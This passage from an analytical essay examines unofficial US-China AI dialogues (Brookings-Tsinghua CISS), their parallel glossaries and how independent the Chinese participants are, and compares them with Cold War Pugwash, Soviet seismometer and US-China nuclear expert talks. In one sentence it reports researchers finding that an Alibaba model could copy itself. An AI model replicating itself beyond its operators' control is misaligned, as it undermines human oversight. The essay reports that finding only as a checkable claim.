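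Hass told Edelman in the Brookings podcast from Geneva that progress had been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then a sudden jump. Xiao said at the webinar that the talks had met their original aims of building a channel and some mutual understanding, but that political tension had limited them and each new round of sanctions made them harder. Neither named a meeting that had failed.

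### Two glossaries

The best-known product of the series is a glossary of AI terms. Forrest called it a "common glossary" and credited it with helping the two presidents agree in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. But Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) describes "parallel glossaries", one written by American experts and the other by Chinese experts. The two teams agreed on which words needed defining but not on a single set of definitions.

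The glossary work is slow. At the twelfth round, in Munich in February 2025, the teams proposed 20 AI risk terms and each side then wrote its own definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Brookings added nine terms to its published list that March and one more in January 2026. Xiao said the teams were encouraged by the example of the five main nuclear powers, which published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussion.

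Dong Ting of CISS, who joined the terminology group in September 2023, defended the decision to write separate definitions. She said that when the group discussed "meaningful human control", it was trying to find out why the two sides understood the phrase differently. She also said that substantive dialogue between the countries had become increasingly difficult in those years. The glossary therefore gave the teams useful work when they could do little else.

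Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), the Chinese list, is poor evidence of how independent anyone is. It begins by defining a weapon as an instrument used, among other things, "to directly kill the enemy's effective forces". "Effective forces" is stock vocabulary in Chinese military writing, so the working group probably started from official definitions, as an American group would naturally start from the Pentagon's. A definition close to official usage is more helpful here than an original one, because the Americans want to know what a Chinese officer means by the word.

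### Complaints about scripts

The harshest testimony about unofficial talks with China predates the Brookings series. It appears in *Think Tanks*, a chapter in the Hoover Institution's 2019 report on Chinese influence in the United States. The chapter draws on 2018 interviews with 17 analysts at 11 think tanks in Washington and New York. Nearly all were China specialists, and about half had worked for the US government.

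Several participants said that talks with Chinese colleagues had become less candid under Xi Jinping. One had moved away from Track II because the Chinese had little to say "beyond the Xi catechism", even in private. Another avoided many joint events because the agenda, the speakers and the writing all had to fit a Chinese narrative. Analysts also described visitors who arrived with lists of questions, presumably from officials in Beijing, and asked more when a summit was near. A Chinese scholar told one analyst that every meeting with an American expert leads to a written report.

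According to the chapter, Chinese participants were cautious because they were afraid to say anything in front of their peers that could get them into trouble at home. Much of the caution therefore came from having colleagues present, which helps to explain why so many organisers valued dinners, where a professor can tell one American over a drink what she would not say with a dozen compatriots listening.

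*Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* draws on interviews by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises wealthy donors, with an unspecified number of organisers, participants and policymakers. It found that Chinese participants often read prepared statements that follow the Party line in formal sessions, and may speak more frankly outside them. Several interviewees recommended evening drinks. It suggests that participants may first need to "tick the box" of stating the official position, after which they can report the private conversation selectively.

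If Chinese delegates speak more frankly over dinner than in formal sessions, two honest witnesses could describe the same meeting very differently. An American who left after the last formal session would report a series of prepared statements, while one who stayed for dinner might report a good argument. But the frankness at dinner may also be calculated, since a delegate who wants an American to believe something will be more persuasive if he says it in confidence.

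A 2023 review by RAND, an American research organisation, puts more weight on the relationship between the governments. It concluded that growing mistrust was stifling the effects of unofficial US-China dialogues, but still recommended a new one, on long-term coexistence. According to the CSIS brief, from about two years later, when officials show no interest in new thinking, Chinese participants run a professional risk if their ideas seem to depart from the Party's line. It adds that some have responded by spending more time on dialogues with countries with which Beijing expects progress.

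This finding qualifies what Hass says about the Brookings talks, and it comes from a project that the Brookings centre he directs ran with CSIS. Both can be true, because officials in both capitals have been interested in military AI, so a Chinese expert with a new idea about it would face less of this risk than one with a new idea about Taiwan. But her freedom would depend on the government's continued interest, and could shrink quickly if that interest faded.

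### Xiao Qian and her colleagues

Chinese participants describe themselves as experts with their own worries about AI. In the 2026 CISS collection, Xiao writes that she has "personally observed" many experts on both sides who share similar concerns about where AI is heading, whatever their political differences. On the Tsinghua CISS podcast *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust* (2026), she also raised the criticism that Track II is "merely talking" with her guests, who included Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar in Shanghai, and a research director from the technology company Alibaba.

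At the 2025 webinar, Xiao argued that scholars should do the research in advance because governments may not yet be ready to discuss these subjects directly. Sun Chenghao, writing in the same CISS collection, expects unofficial (Track II) talks to build a consensus among experts that can later support official ones. He suggests extending the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to other strategic systems, and using Track II talks to work out which ones. Readers can't tell from his essay whether he thought of this himself or proposed it because somebody in government wanted to see how Americans would react.

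Xiao also said the Chinese team prepares by drawing on a pool of nearly 30 experts, many of whom do not attend every round. The experts hold internal meetings from time to time, which Xiao said are for learning about new technology and discussing it. The team could easily use these meetings to agree on its message as well, as Americans suspected was happening in the coordination sessions during the nuclear talks, but any serious delegation meets beforehand.

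The Chinese speakers at the webinar disagreed slightly in public about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses humans at all kinds of thinking. Hass had the impression that the Chinese were more sceptical about AGI than the Americans. Dong answered that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years, though many doubted that large language models were the only route. Lu, who spoke after her and stressed that the view was only his own, did not believe that the current technical approach would lead to AGI. Xiao later said that there was a "very fierce debate" on the question in China.

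Dong had also offered a philosophical explanation for the gap between the two countries, saying that Chinese thinkers see intelligence as something that accumulates through experience and is never complete. Xiao's remark makes this less convincing, because a national tradition can't explain why Chinese scientists disagree with one another. Their disagreement makes the three of them look like ordinary academics, since a delegation with an agreed message would probably have settled beforehand what to say about AGI, which was bound to come up.

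They risked little by disagreeing, since China had no official date for the arrival of AGI to contradict. A journalist in the audience asked a harder question, about how the two countries' approaches to military AI were similar and where they might diverge. Nobody answered. "Crickets," said Schneider, who then pointed out that no one in the dialogue could speak for either country's armed forces. She added that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the Americans were still waiting for comparable public statements from China.

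The Chinese panellists may have had an innocent reason for staying silent, since an academic who describes unpublished military policy to foreigners may be breaking the secrecy law. When the next question was about an arms race, Lu replied that China was very concerned about one and was restraining itself. His answer could have come from a foreign ministry briefing. Xiao's 2026 essay is similar. She asks Washington for "a shift in mindset" and praises Beijing's openness to dialogue, but asks nothing comparable of the Chinese government.

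The Americans criticize their own side more freely, as Hass did over the official AI meeting of 2024. The nearest Chinese equivalent in the testimony is second-hand. Edelman told Hass he had heard "out of Beijing" that the technology was moving too fast for even the Chinese government to keep up, and he thought this was an important admission. The criticism is mild, and it would also be a good argument for giving Chinese regulators more staff.

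### When the message is what matters

Jones considers message delivery a failure of Track II proper, but not useless. He writes on the CIPS blog that hearing a position directly is better than hearing it second or third hand. Later American accounts suggest that a message can sometimes be more useful than a discussion.

In the summer of 2020, parts of the Chinese military apparently believed that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea. A former US policymaker who worked at the Pentagon at the time told Founders Pledge that Chinese officials were worried enough to send signals through Track II and Track 1.5 talks. The warnings reached the Pentagon's leaders, who called their Chinese counterparts to say that no attack was coming. This is one person's account, and the Pentagon may have had other sources. But if it is right, the Chinese participants helped by passing on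 their officials' concerns, and an independent professor offering personal views would have been less useful.

Chinese participants have also tried out ideas on Americans, as the sanctioned channel view predicts. Hoping that US policy on China would change under Joe Biden, they used private dialogues to put "as many concrete feelers on the table as possible", according to an article in The Asan Forum, a journal on Asian affairs. They also asked for envoys of Xi and Biden to meet as soon as possible after Biden took office on 20 January 2021. That request makes sense only if someone in Beijing wanted the meeting.

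Both examples come from moments when Beijing urgently wanted to tell Washington something, and neither concerns AI. Beijing may have no message to deliver at a routine session on how to define "autonomy".

### Reasons to discount each witness

People who run dialogues have an interest in saying that dialogues work. Edelman gave his account on a Brookings podcast, interviewed by a Brookings colleague who takes part in the same talks. Forrest was praising a project he had paid for. Founders Pledge, which has made or advised on a $100,000 grant for the Brookings talks, puts the usual cost of a session at $100,000 to $300,000. Funders want to hear about results before they pay for another. Chinese organisers can gain too. One think-tank director told an American analyst that a university's party secretary had given him a bonus of several hundred thousand dollars for the prestige of an event he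 had brought there.

I would trust these people's awkward admissions more than their praise for the dialogues. Founders Pledge had good reason to present the talks it funds as friendly exchanges among scholars, but it quotes an interviewee who said that some dialogues are "stacked with collectors" from China's Ministry of State Security and other bodies. It also warns that self-promotion makes some claims for Track II difficult to evaluate. The CSIS brief recommends more dialogue but admits that Chinese participants take risks by saying anything new.

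Critics have their own bias. Jones sets such a demanding standard for Track II that a Chinese delegation could argue intelligently for two days and still fail it. He bases his judgment on dialogues in Asia, but his blog post doesn't give their number or dates, so readers can't tell how many were about technology.

Who attends the talks also skews these accounts. An analyst who finds them pointless stops going, as one of the 17 in the Hoover study largely had, and then can't report whether they improve. Those who keep attending mostly find them worthwhile. Chinese hosts also sometimes try to influence which Americans are invited. The Hoover chapter mentions a meeting involving Fu Ying, then chair of the Chinese legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee, for which a US think tank was under strong pressure to exclude a well-known China specialist. The chapter does not say who applied the pressure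 or whether Fu knew of it. Either way, Americans whom Beijing dislikes are less likely to be in the room and able to report what happened.

Confidentiality makes these accounts hard to correct. Witnesses describe moods and methods but seldom repeat an actual exchange, because they have promised not to. Chinese participants who speak publicly know that their employers can listen, so their public agreement with Beijing is weak evidence of what they say in private, and the open disagreement over AGI is somewhat stronger evidence than it would otherwise be.

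### Do the accounts conflict?

A report from another dialogue series suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the subject under discussion. *The Continued Importance of the U.S.-China Cyber Dialogue* (CFR, 2017) is an American participant's account of the tenth round of cybersecurity talks between CSIS and CICIR, a Beijing institute with ties to Chinese intelligence. The January 2017 meeting was Track 1.5, meaning that government officials took part. According to the account, the Chinese participants did not speak as official representatives and "there were differences among the group".

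The differences seem to have been mostly about issues that did not directly involve China. Russia's hacking of the Democratic National Committee kept coming up, although it was not on the agenda. Some of the Chinese participants thought the American response was too late and too weak to deter anyone. There was also some interest in having a neutral third party identify who was behind an attack, although China's official position was that identifying attackers is hard, if not impossible. The discussion of US-China relations covered "little new ground". The Chinese participants defended their country's new cybersecurity law and complained that Washington had not embraced China's internet conference.

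The same delegates spoke within the same few days, so their employers and the travel rules cannot explain the change. They could speak more freely about Russia and America than about Chinese law. The AI webinar was similar: participants argued openly about AGI, then said nothing about the armed forces. An organiser who wants to hear what Chinese experts think should therefore begin with a technical question or a hypothetical accident, as Schneider did, because starting with Taiwan will probably lead to the responses Jones heard.

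Most of the accounts can be true together because they describe different things. Jones wrote about the China-Canada meeting and about dialogues in Asia and South Asia. The Hoover analysts covered the whole range of US-China disputes, shortly after Xi removed the limit on presidential terms. Edelman and Hass describe a small group that has met repeatedly to discuss accidents that neither government wants.

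The accounts still conflict over Jones's claim that the people Beijing sends are there "only" to deliver a message. The claim is wrong as a general rule, since Chinese participants disagreed in front of foreigners in both the cyber talks and the AI webinar. But the friendlier witnesses sometimes imply more than they have shown. None describes a Chinese participant opposing a Chinese policy in the room, or giving up a position Beijing cared about because an American had the better argument. Such things may have happened at dinner, where the rules of the dialogue would keep them private.

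Even a frank exchange leaves Americans unsure what the Chinese government will do. Kyle Chan, who studies China at Brookings, made this point in October 2026, after the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to official AI talks. Brookings and CISS had been talking for seven years by then. Chan told a Brookings audience that an official dialogue matters because it shows a "green light from the top in China", China Daily reported.

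## Earlier talks with Soviet and Chinese nuclear scientists

Scientists from rival states have met unofficially to discuss nuclear weapons since the 1950s. Some archives have since opened, and many participants have published their recollections. Soviet scientists in these meetings were close to their government, and some historians credit them with changing its policy. Chinese nuclear experts came to speak quite freely to Americans, but the Chinese government ignored the experts' advice on the question the Americans cared about most.

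### The Pugwash conferences

The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Some of the Americans had political connections, including Henry Kissinger, who attended several meetings in the 1960s before he entered the White House. But Soviet participants often had privileged access to their leaders, who respected scientists, while American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention, according to Evangelista (2023) in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*.

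Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell University, had earlier made the fullest case for the scientists' influence in his book *Unarmed Forces*. Its central argument, which Founders Pledge quotes, is that the Party's general secretary held so much power that anyone who won his support could prevail over the military and the bureaucracy. Soviet moderates also needed their foreign contacts, because the state kept even basic figures on the military balance so secret that the moderates had to get them from Americans. Physics Today's review of the book adds that the establishment in both countries tended to dismiss the scientists as "amateurs", which would have made a leader's support more valuable.

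If Evangelista is right, a scientist's ties to government are poor evidence that he has no opinions of his own. A Soviet physicist without such ties might have been more independent, but he probably would not have influenced policy.

Admirers of Pugwash usually cite two successes, a test ban and a limit on missile defences. In the early 1960s the United States wanted to send inspectors into the Soviet Union to tell earthquakes from secret nuclear tests, and Moscow objected. Pugwash participants suggested using sealed automatic seismometers, or "black boxes", instead. Two senior American officials credited the participants with a breakthrough, but the governments never used the boxes. The treaty they signed in 1963 banned all tests except underground ones, which avoided the problem the boxes were meant to solve. The proposal may have helped keep the negotiations going.

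*Arms Control Physics*, by Frank von Hippel, recounts that American scientists told Soviet colleagues in 1964 that missile defences would not work against a determined adversary. Eight years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which strictly limited such systems. Some political scientists attribute the treaty to an epistemic community, a cross-border network of experts with shared beliefs about a problem. They argue that American specialists developed the theory behind the treaty and that it then spread to the Soviet Union.

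*The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study posted on a forum for effective altruists, gives the talks less credit. It suggests that they at most made Soviet negotiators keen on extensive limits, and that ordinary bargaining might have produced a similar treaty anyway. Mikhail Millionshchikov, a senior Soviet participant, gave them more credit in a 1972 draft report to the leaders of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. He traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals, including the ABM Treaty and the ban on biological weapons. However, he was accounting for 15 years of meetings with foreigners, which gave him a strong reason to list as many agreements as he could.

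A participant with ties to intelligence could also be worth hearing. In 1967 Antonín Šnejdárek, who was involved in both Pugwash and Czech intelligence, told Kissinger that the Soviets worried about an American rapprochement with China. Moscow is unlikely to have wanted Washington to know that. Founders Pledge, which recounts the conversation, doubts that it changed history, since Kissinger might well have thought of approaching China anyway.

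### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The best-documented case of a Soviet scientist affecting policy began in 1985 and involved Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Velikhov had advised the government on arms control since the Brezhnev years. He accompanied Mikhail Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became a close adviser. Three physicists who worked with Velikhov describe much of this case in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

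On 6 August 1985 the Soviet leader, Gorbachev, suspended nuclear tests. President Reagan was not interested in joining him, and American opponents of a ban argued that the Soviets could cheat. At a conference in Copenhagen that October, Velikhov proposed that scientists set up their own laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. "We do not need anyone's permission to make it," he said, but in *Interview of Yevgeny Velikhov at Kurchatov Institute, Moscow Oct. 14, 1997*, he told the Canadian sociologist Metta Spencer that he had talked to Gorbachev beforehand and had an agreement when he went to Copenhagen, though formal permission came later.

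In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, Thomas Cochran of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, proposed a joint project with the Soviet Academy in which American and Soviet scientists would run seismic stations around the main test sites in Kazakhstan and Nevada. Velikhov spent the weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed.

When American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan with their instruments on 9 July, Velikhov still had no final decision, by his own account. The Politburo, the Party's top committee, discussed the question at a tense meeting about the Chernobyl disaster. Some officials objected that the Americans were offering nothing equivalent in Nevada. The defence ministry thought 300 kilometres from the test site was too close and spoke of high treason. A senior Party official had promised to support Velikhov, but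 the Politburo called for more study.

After everyone else had left, Velikhov asked Gorbachev what to do, since the Americans were already there. "Okay, you follow the discussion," Gorbachev said. Velikhov took this to mean that he was more or less free to act, and the project went ahead.

Soviet seismologists waited two more years to work in Nevada. The two teams set off chemical explosions to measure how well the rock carried vibrations. According to Velikhov, the ground in Nevada weakened the signal twice as much as the hard rock in Kazakhstan, so a Soviet test looked bigger from a distance than an American test of the same size. He thought this explained American claims that the Soviet Union had broken a 150-kiloton limit.

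The clearest political effect was in Washington, where the House of Representatives voted in August 1986 to stop American tests above one kiloton for as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. In October 1992 President George H. W. Bush signed a law that halted American testing and required talks on a complete ban. Those talks led to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force.

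### How much credit the scientists deserve

A sceptic would say that Velikhov was an officially approved channel, carrying out Gorbachev's policy. Gorbachev had already stopped nuclear testing and needed Americans to believe it, and scientists with seismometers could persuade Congress more easily than a Soviet ambassador could. The conversation before Copenhagen supports this reading.

The Politburo meeting fits it less well. The defence ministry opposed the project, the committee withheld its approval, and Gorbachev left Velikhov to take the risk. If an American had asked in July 1986 whether Velikhov spoke for Moscow, Gorbachev and the generals would have given different answers. But the only evidence here for the conversation with Gorbachev is Velikhov's own account from 11 years later, in which he is the hero.

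Much of this history comes from participants. *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, a set of interview notes, reports that Evangelista had worked in the Soviet archives and found less there than one might hope. The publisher of his book acknowledges that many observers consider the activists' influence negligible and give Reagan sole credit for ending the Cold War. Evangelista also lists other reasons for Soviet restraint, including the cost of the arms race and the memory of the Second World War. Either could have made Gorbachev receptive to a test ban regardless of what Velikhov told him.

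The scientists also lost some arguments. After Reagan announced a space-based missile shield in 1983, Velikhov chaired a group that reported on its deficiencies. He and his colleague Roald Sagdeev argued that Moscow should develop cheap countermeasures rather than its own shield, and Gorbachev adopted that approach. But the Party leadership and the defence and foreign ministries remained convinced that the Americans would succeed, and pressed this view on Gorbachev. "I was not strong enough to counteract it," Velikhov told Spencer. Gorbachev then refused to make an agreement on missiles in Europe unless the shield was limited. Velikhov thought this wasted half a year.

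At first, the Americans in these talks did not know how well connected their counterparts were. "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know," von Hippel recalls in *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control PART3* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021). He and his colleagues did not learn that Velikhov and Sagdeev were advising Gorbachev until after Gorbachev took power.

Velikhov founded the Committee of Soviet Scientists to work with American groups that did not want to deal with the official Academy, though the committee was itself part of the Academy. A suspicious American could have called it a front with some justification, but it gave von Hippel and Cochran a route to the Soviet leader. Western organisers who worry about how independent a new Chinese institute is should also ask which senior officials its director can reach.

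### Chinese weapons scientists

In 1988 the arms control committee of the US National Academy of Sciences began talks with Chinese nuclear scientists. The best-known figure on the Chinese side was Hu Side, a physicist who had designed nuclear weapons and later directed the organisation that develops them. Wheeler quotes an account of the early years by Li Bin, a physicist from the same weapons establishment who is now a professor at Tsinghua. The Chinese scientists at first discussed only technical subjects, such as the effects of nuclear war, using graphs and formulas. As they gained confidence they moved on to policy, and they sent younger colleagues to train at American universities. By 2011, according to Li, most of those trainees had important roles in China's nuclear dialogues.

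Hu could act as a spokesman when required. In 1999 a congressional committee published a report accusing China of stealing American warhead designs, around the time American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Scientists from the American weapons laboratories were visiting China at the time, and Hu opened a dinner for them with what sounded like a rehearsed speech denouncing both the report and the bombing. Official exchanges between the two countries' laboratories ended, but he went on meeting Americans unofficially. In 2010 he made a suggestion about missile defence that an American participant developed into a proposal for government experts from both countries to jointly analyse the American system.

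The academy talks also produced a glossary of about 1,000 nuclear terms, published in Washington and Beijing in 2008. Chinese participants told Americans that this experience helped persuade China to lead work on a similar glossary among the five main nuclear powers. Xiao Qian of CISS later cited the five-power glossary as encouragement for the AI talks.

One member of the American glossary team, the Harvard political scientist Iain Johnston, had already asked whether such contacts changed China's aims. In a 1996 article, *Learning versus Adaptation*, he examined why China had become more active in arms control during the 1980s and 1990s, and whether its leaders' underlying beliefs had changed along with their behaviour. He counted it as learning if they had come to think differently about security, perhaps no longer assuming that one country's gain was another's loss. It was adaptation if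 they had kept their old assumptions and changed only their tactics, because staying out of negotiations had become harmful or embarrassing.

Johnston concluded that the change was mostly adaptation. In his 2008 book *Social States*, he gave more weight to persuasion and China's concern for its reputation. Both findings are compatible with Li's account, because a generation of specialists can learn a great deal from foreigners while the leaders they advise keep the same goals.

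### Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue

From 2004 to 2019, Chinese and American experts, military officers and officials also met once or twice a year in Beijing and Hawaii for the Track 1.5 talks on nuclear weapons that Wheeler studied. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency paid about $5 million for 22 meetings, according to *Taking Stock* (Roberts, 2020), a review by participants from both countries. Its editor, Brad Roberts, is a former Pentagon official who helped organise the talks for a time.

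The Chinese organisers had links to the armed forces and the foreign ministry and, as one might expect, the Chinese delegates arrived in the first years with "stilted, pre-cooked talking points", as two American participants write in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (Santoro and Gromoll, 2020). The two sides also misunderstood each other's vocabulary. To the Chinese, "deterrence" suggested blackmail, and they looked alarmed when an American spoke of strengthening it. Agreeing on basic concepts took four or five years.

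From the late 2000s, Chinese delegates regularly disagreed among themselves. Roberts writes that in 2008 a debate about China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first "erupted in front of us". The Americans learned that Chinese leaders had reviewed whether to keep the promise, drop it or attach conditions. They also heard Chinese experts argue about whether China needed to be able to hit the United States with thousands of warheads or only to leave some doubt about whether one might get through.

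In the AI talks and the earlier cyber talks, Chinese participants disagreed mainly about subjects on which their government had little at stake. In the nuclear talks, they argued about the most sensitive part of their country's defence policy in front of serving American officers. These delegates were closer to the state than most AI professors are, so closeness to the state does not by itself prevent open disagreement. It may matter more that the same people met for several years, or that the government had not settled its own view on the subject. Wheeler warns, however, that outsiders may be unable to tell how closely such arguments reflect the debate inside China.

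The Americans wanted the talks to lead to an official dialogue. President Obama's administration invited China to begin one, and by 2013 had waited two years for an answer. Chinese participants said publicly in the meetings that they favoured accepting. Roberts reports that the Party had rejected the "apparently unanimous" advice of its experts. One expert told the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us".

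These remarks are among the strongest evidence for the semi-autonomous expert view, which predicts that participants will lobby officials at home and often fail. They are not conclusive, because complaining that Beijing would not listen may also have been a way to keep the Americans coming while China avoided official talks. According to Roberts, some of the experts wanted official talks mainly as another place to condemn American policy. But if the complaint was a tactic, it worked badly, since Beijing's refusal was one of the main reasons the Americans ended the series.

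Americans also said things in the talks that their government would not say in public. Beijing wanted Washington to accept that each country could retaliate against the other with nuclear weapons. Santoro and Gromoll report that some very senior American delegates readily called this an "objective fact" but explained that no president could admit it to Congress, the public or allies such as Japan. A Chinese official who thought those delegates spoke for their government would have expected a declaration that Washington never made.

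### What participants learned, and why the talks stopped

Retired Major General Yao Yunzhu, who wrote a Chinese assessment for Roberts, thought the talks had convinced the Americans that China's no-first-use policy was genuine, though they still doubted it would hold in extreme circumstances. The Americans came to understand why Chinese experts were not reassured by promises that American missile defences were too limited to stop a large attack. China planned to strike back with the few missiles that survived an American first strike, and even a limited defence might stop those.

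Roberts complains that American policy did not adapt to what American experts learned at the meetings, and that officials seemed to be losing interest in reassuring China at all. The gap between experts and leaders that frustrated the Chinese participants therefore existed on the American side too.

Some of what the Americans learned also went out of date. Chinese participants said for years that their country wanted a "lean and effective" nuclear force and would not seek parity with the United States. After the 2008 debate, they reported that leaders had decided to improve the quality of China's weapons because a large increase in numbers would contradict the country's "peaceful rise". By 2020 Roberts was asking whether that reasoning still guided Chinese planning. China's expansion has probably added a few hundred warheads to the world total in the past three years, according to von Hippel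 and colleagues. That increase is well short of parity but hard to reconcile with the earlier reasoning. The participants may have described their government's policy quite accurately in 2008, but they had no power to keep it in place.

The two sides gave different explanations for the end of the talks. China postponed the Beijing meeting due in 2018 and did not hold one in 2019, and no officers from its missile force came to Hawaii that year. The Americans concluded that the meetings were producing fewer insights. They had also repeatedly threatened to stop if China would not begin official talks, and concluded that they had to follow through. Yao stressed American sanctions on a Chinese military department and its leader, and the treatment of Chinese participants at American airports. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency ended its support in 2019 and formally closed the series in early 2020.

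Roberts, like Santoro and Gromoll, still judges the talks worthwhile. They had helped run or attended the meetings, and the agency that paid for the talks also paid for Santoro and Gromoll's review, so their approval is unsurprising. Their lists of failures are more persuasive for the same reason, and both lists include the failure to start official talks.

Unofficial nuclear talks later resumed with private funding. Founders Pledge, which advised on a $200,000 grant for the talks, cites a Reuters report that Chinese delegates offered assurances that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan. It adds that such claims need careful checking. The Americans' experience with the "lean and effective" force suggests also asking how long such assurances are likely to last.

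### The case for waiting

Peter Jones thinks Beijing sends people to such meetings only to deliver a message, but he would still keep the talks going. He cites the unofficial US-Iran meetings, which became useful only once both governments wanted a nuclear deal. Even in the years when the Iranians recited statements, they usually reported back home that the Americans they most wanted to influence did not believe them, which may have helped a little to change minds in Tehran. Jones writes for CIPS that if the organisers had given up during the "lean years", the channels would not have existed when the governments needed them.

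The Pentagon agency did the opposite with China. Jones's example does not prove the agency wrong, because people hear little about dialogues that ended after participants had recited statements for ten years. A funder also has to consider that Beijing may have liked the unofficial talks because they gave it a reason to refuse official ones. By the later years, Chinese participants were telling the Americans that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones worked so well.

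In the Iranian case, the participants in the meetings changed quickly once the leaders were serious. Organisers can check whether the same happens with AI. If Beijing is serious about the official AI dialogue it has agreed to, the Chinese delegations to Track II should soon include new people closer to the official negotiators. A Western host might regret that they were less independent, but their arrival would be a good sign.

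### How far the comparison fits AI

Some of the people are the same in the nuclear and AI talks. General Yao sits on the academic committee of CISS, and Li Bin also works at Tsinghua. But the subject and the experts' position are very different. Almost everything Hu Side knew about warheads was a state secret, and the state employed nearly everyone who knew it. AI expertise is spread across universities and companies, and much of it is published.

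A Chinese AI professor can therefore say much more about the technology without breaking the law, and foreigners can check some of those claims. When researchers in Shanghai reported that an Alibaba model could copy itself, anyone with enough computing power could download the model and repeat the test, which no outsider could do with a Chinese missile. AI scientists should find it easier than weapons scientists did to show that they are speaking for themselves on technical questions.

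Chinese AI academics are much less able to deliver anything than Velikhov was. With Gorbachev's backing, he borrowed a nuclear-armed cruiser from the Black Sea Fleet for a day in July 1989 so that American and Soviet physicists could test radiation detectors on a real warhead. He also took members of Congress to a Siberian radar that Washington considered a treaty violation. A professor who wanted to show foreigners how a Chinese company tests its newest model would need the company's consent and probably the government's. American professors have the same difficulty with OpenAI or Anthropic. Cochran's group needed government permits to set up stations in Nevada, but it did not have to persuade a company to reveal commercial secrets to a rival.

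Nuclear tests also shake the ground, so seismometers 200 kilometres away could help to show whether Gorbachev was keeping his word. No instrument outside a data centre can show whether the model inside it is dangerous. The scientists who signed the IDAIS statement in Venice hoped that mechanisms built into chips might eventually help, whereas Velikhov and Cochran could order seismometers and install them within months.

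Evangelista doubts that the Soviet lessons transfer easily to China, even on nuclear weapons. The Soviet economy was smaller than the American one and losing ground from the 1970s, which gave Soviet leaders a reason to want arms limits, whereas China's economy has been growing relative to America's. Contacts between Soviet and American scientists were valuable because they were rare, while Chinese and American scientists have met so often that another meeting matters less. Chinese AI researchers can also learn what American laboratories are doing by reading their papers, so they don't depend on foreign friends as the Soviet moderates did.

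Evangelista also asks whether scientists have privileged access to China's leaders, and whether those leaders could follow their advice against opposition from the security establishment. Andrew Yao's letter from Xi and Zheng Nanning's Politburo briefing suggest that a few AI scientists do have access. Whether their advice could prevail over such opposition is less clear. Velikhov asked for permission to install seismometers when Gorbachev had already stopped testing. A Chinese scientist who asked Xi to hold back the country's most advanced models would be asking him to give up something he wants, and would have to persuade the AI companies' supporters in government as well as the generals.

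## Whether ideas from the talks reach Chinese policy

The Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov could stay behind after a Politburo meeting and ask Gorbachev what to do. Nobody has described a conversation like that between Xi Jinping and an AI scientist, so outsiders have to use dates, names and wording to judge whether the unofficial talks affect Chinese policy. The answer bears on how independent the Chinese academics are, because a professor who picks up an idea abroad, argues for it in Beijing and sometimes wins is doing more than a spokesman who reports home what he hears.

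### How to trace an idea

Suppose Professor Lin hears an American in Geneva propose that AI laboratories report dangerous failures to a regulator within three days. She puts the proposal in her two-page report. A year later a Chinese ministry issues a rule with a three-day deadline.

Lin may deserve the credit, but only if the proposal came up in Geneva before the ministry was working on it, and if she or someone else took it to the officials who drafted the rule. Other explanations for the rule also have to be weaker than this one. For example, if the ministry already makes chemical plants report leaks within three days, it could have applied the same requirement to AI without a professor suggesting it.

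Dates are hard to establish because the talks are private and ministries seldom publish early drafts. Specific ideas are easier to trace. Thousands of people could decide independently that humans should control AI, but far fewer would choose the same deadline. The evidence for who took an idea to the ministry is often the claimant's own account, as it was with Velikhov.

Even a complete trail from the talks to a policy would not rule out the view that the academics serve as a sanctioned channel. The ministry might have thought of the deadline first and asked Lin to see how Americans reacted. Signs of a struggle over the idea within China are evidence against this, because a government testing its own idea has little reason to let it stall afterwards or let several groups fight over it.

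### How scholars get ideas into Chinese regulation

Chinese scholars influence regulation, and the best account of how is *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) by Matt Sheehan of Carnegie, which traces each term and requirement in three finished regulations back to its source. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" that starts with a problem in Chinese society or politics. Party ideology, foreign discussion, scholars and companies all shape the debate about the problem, and a government body then turns some of the results into rules.

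The 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms shows how this works. It began in 2017, when ByteDance's news apps angered the Party by choosing what each user read, which weakened its control of the public agenda. While officials were working on the problem, academics and journalists documented the dangerous conditions of food delivery workers, whose schedules were set by algorithms. The final regulation included protections for those workers, although the original complaint had nothing to do with them. Companies influence regulation in the same way. Tencent popularised the term "deep synthesis" as a harmless-sounding replacement for "deepfakes", and the 2022 regulation on fake images and video adopted it.

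Sheehan names two institutions that feed ideas into this process: CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. Xue Lan, who heads the Tsinghua institute, and two CAICT staff have signed IDAIS statements. Xue has also chaired the national expert committee that issued China's AI governance principles in June 2019, four months before the Brookings talks began, and a set of ethical norms in 2021. Those norms already called for humans to keep control of AI. Some participants therefore had a way to influence policy before their dialogue with Americans began, and if one of their ideas appears in a regulation, it did not necessarily come from abroad.

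Sheehan's account, published in July 2023, three months before the first IDAIS meeting, does not cover the subjects that matter most in the safety talks. Control of information was a central aim of all three regulations, and the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, led the work. His cases do not include a rule about AI that escapes human control. They also do not cover nuclear weapons or negotiations with the United States, which other parts of the government handle.

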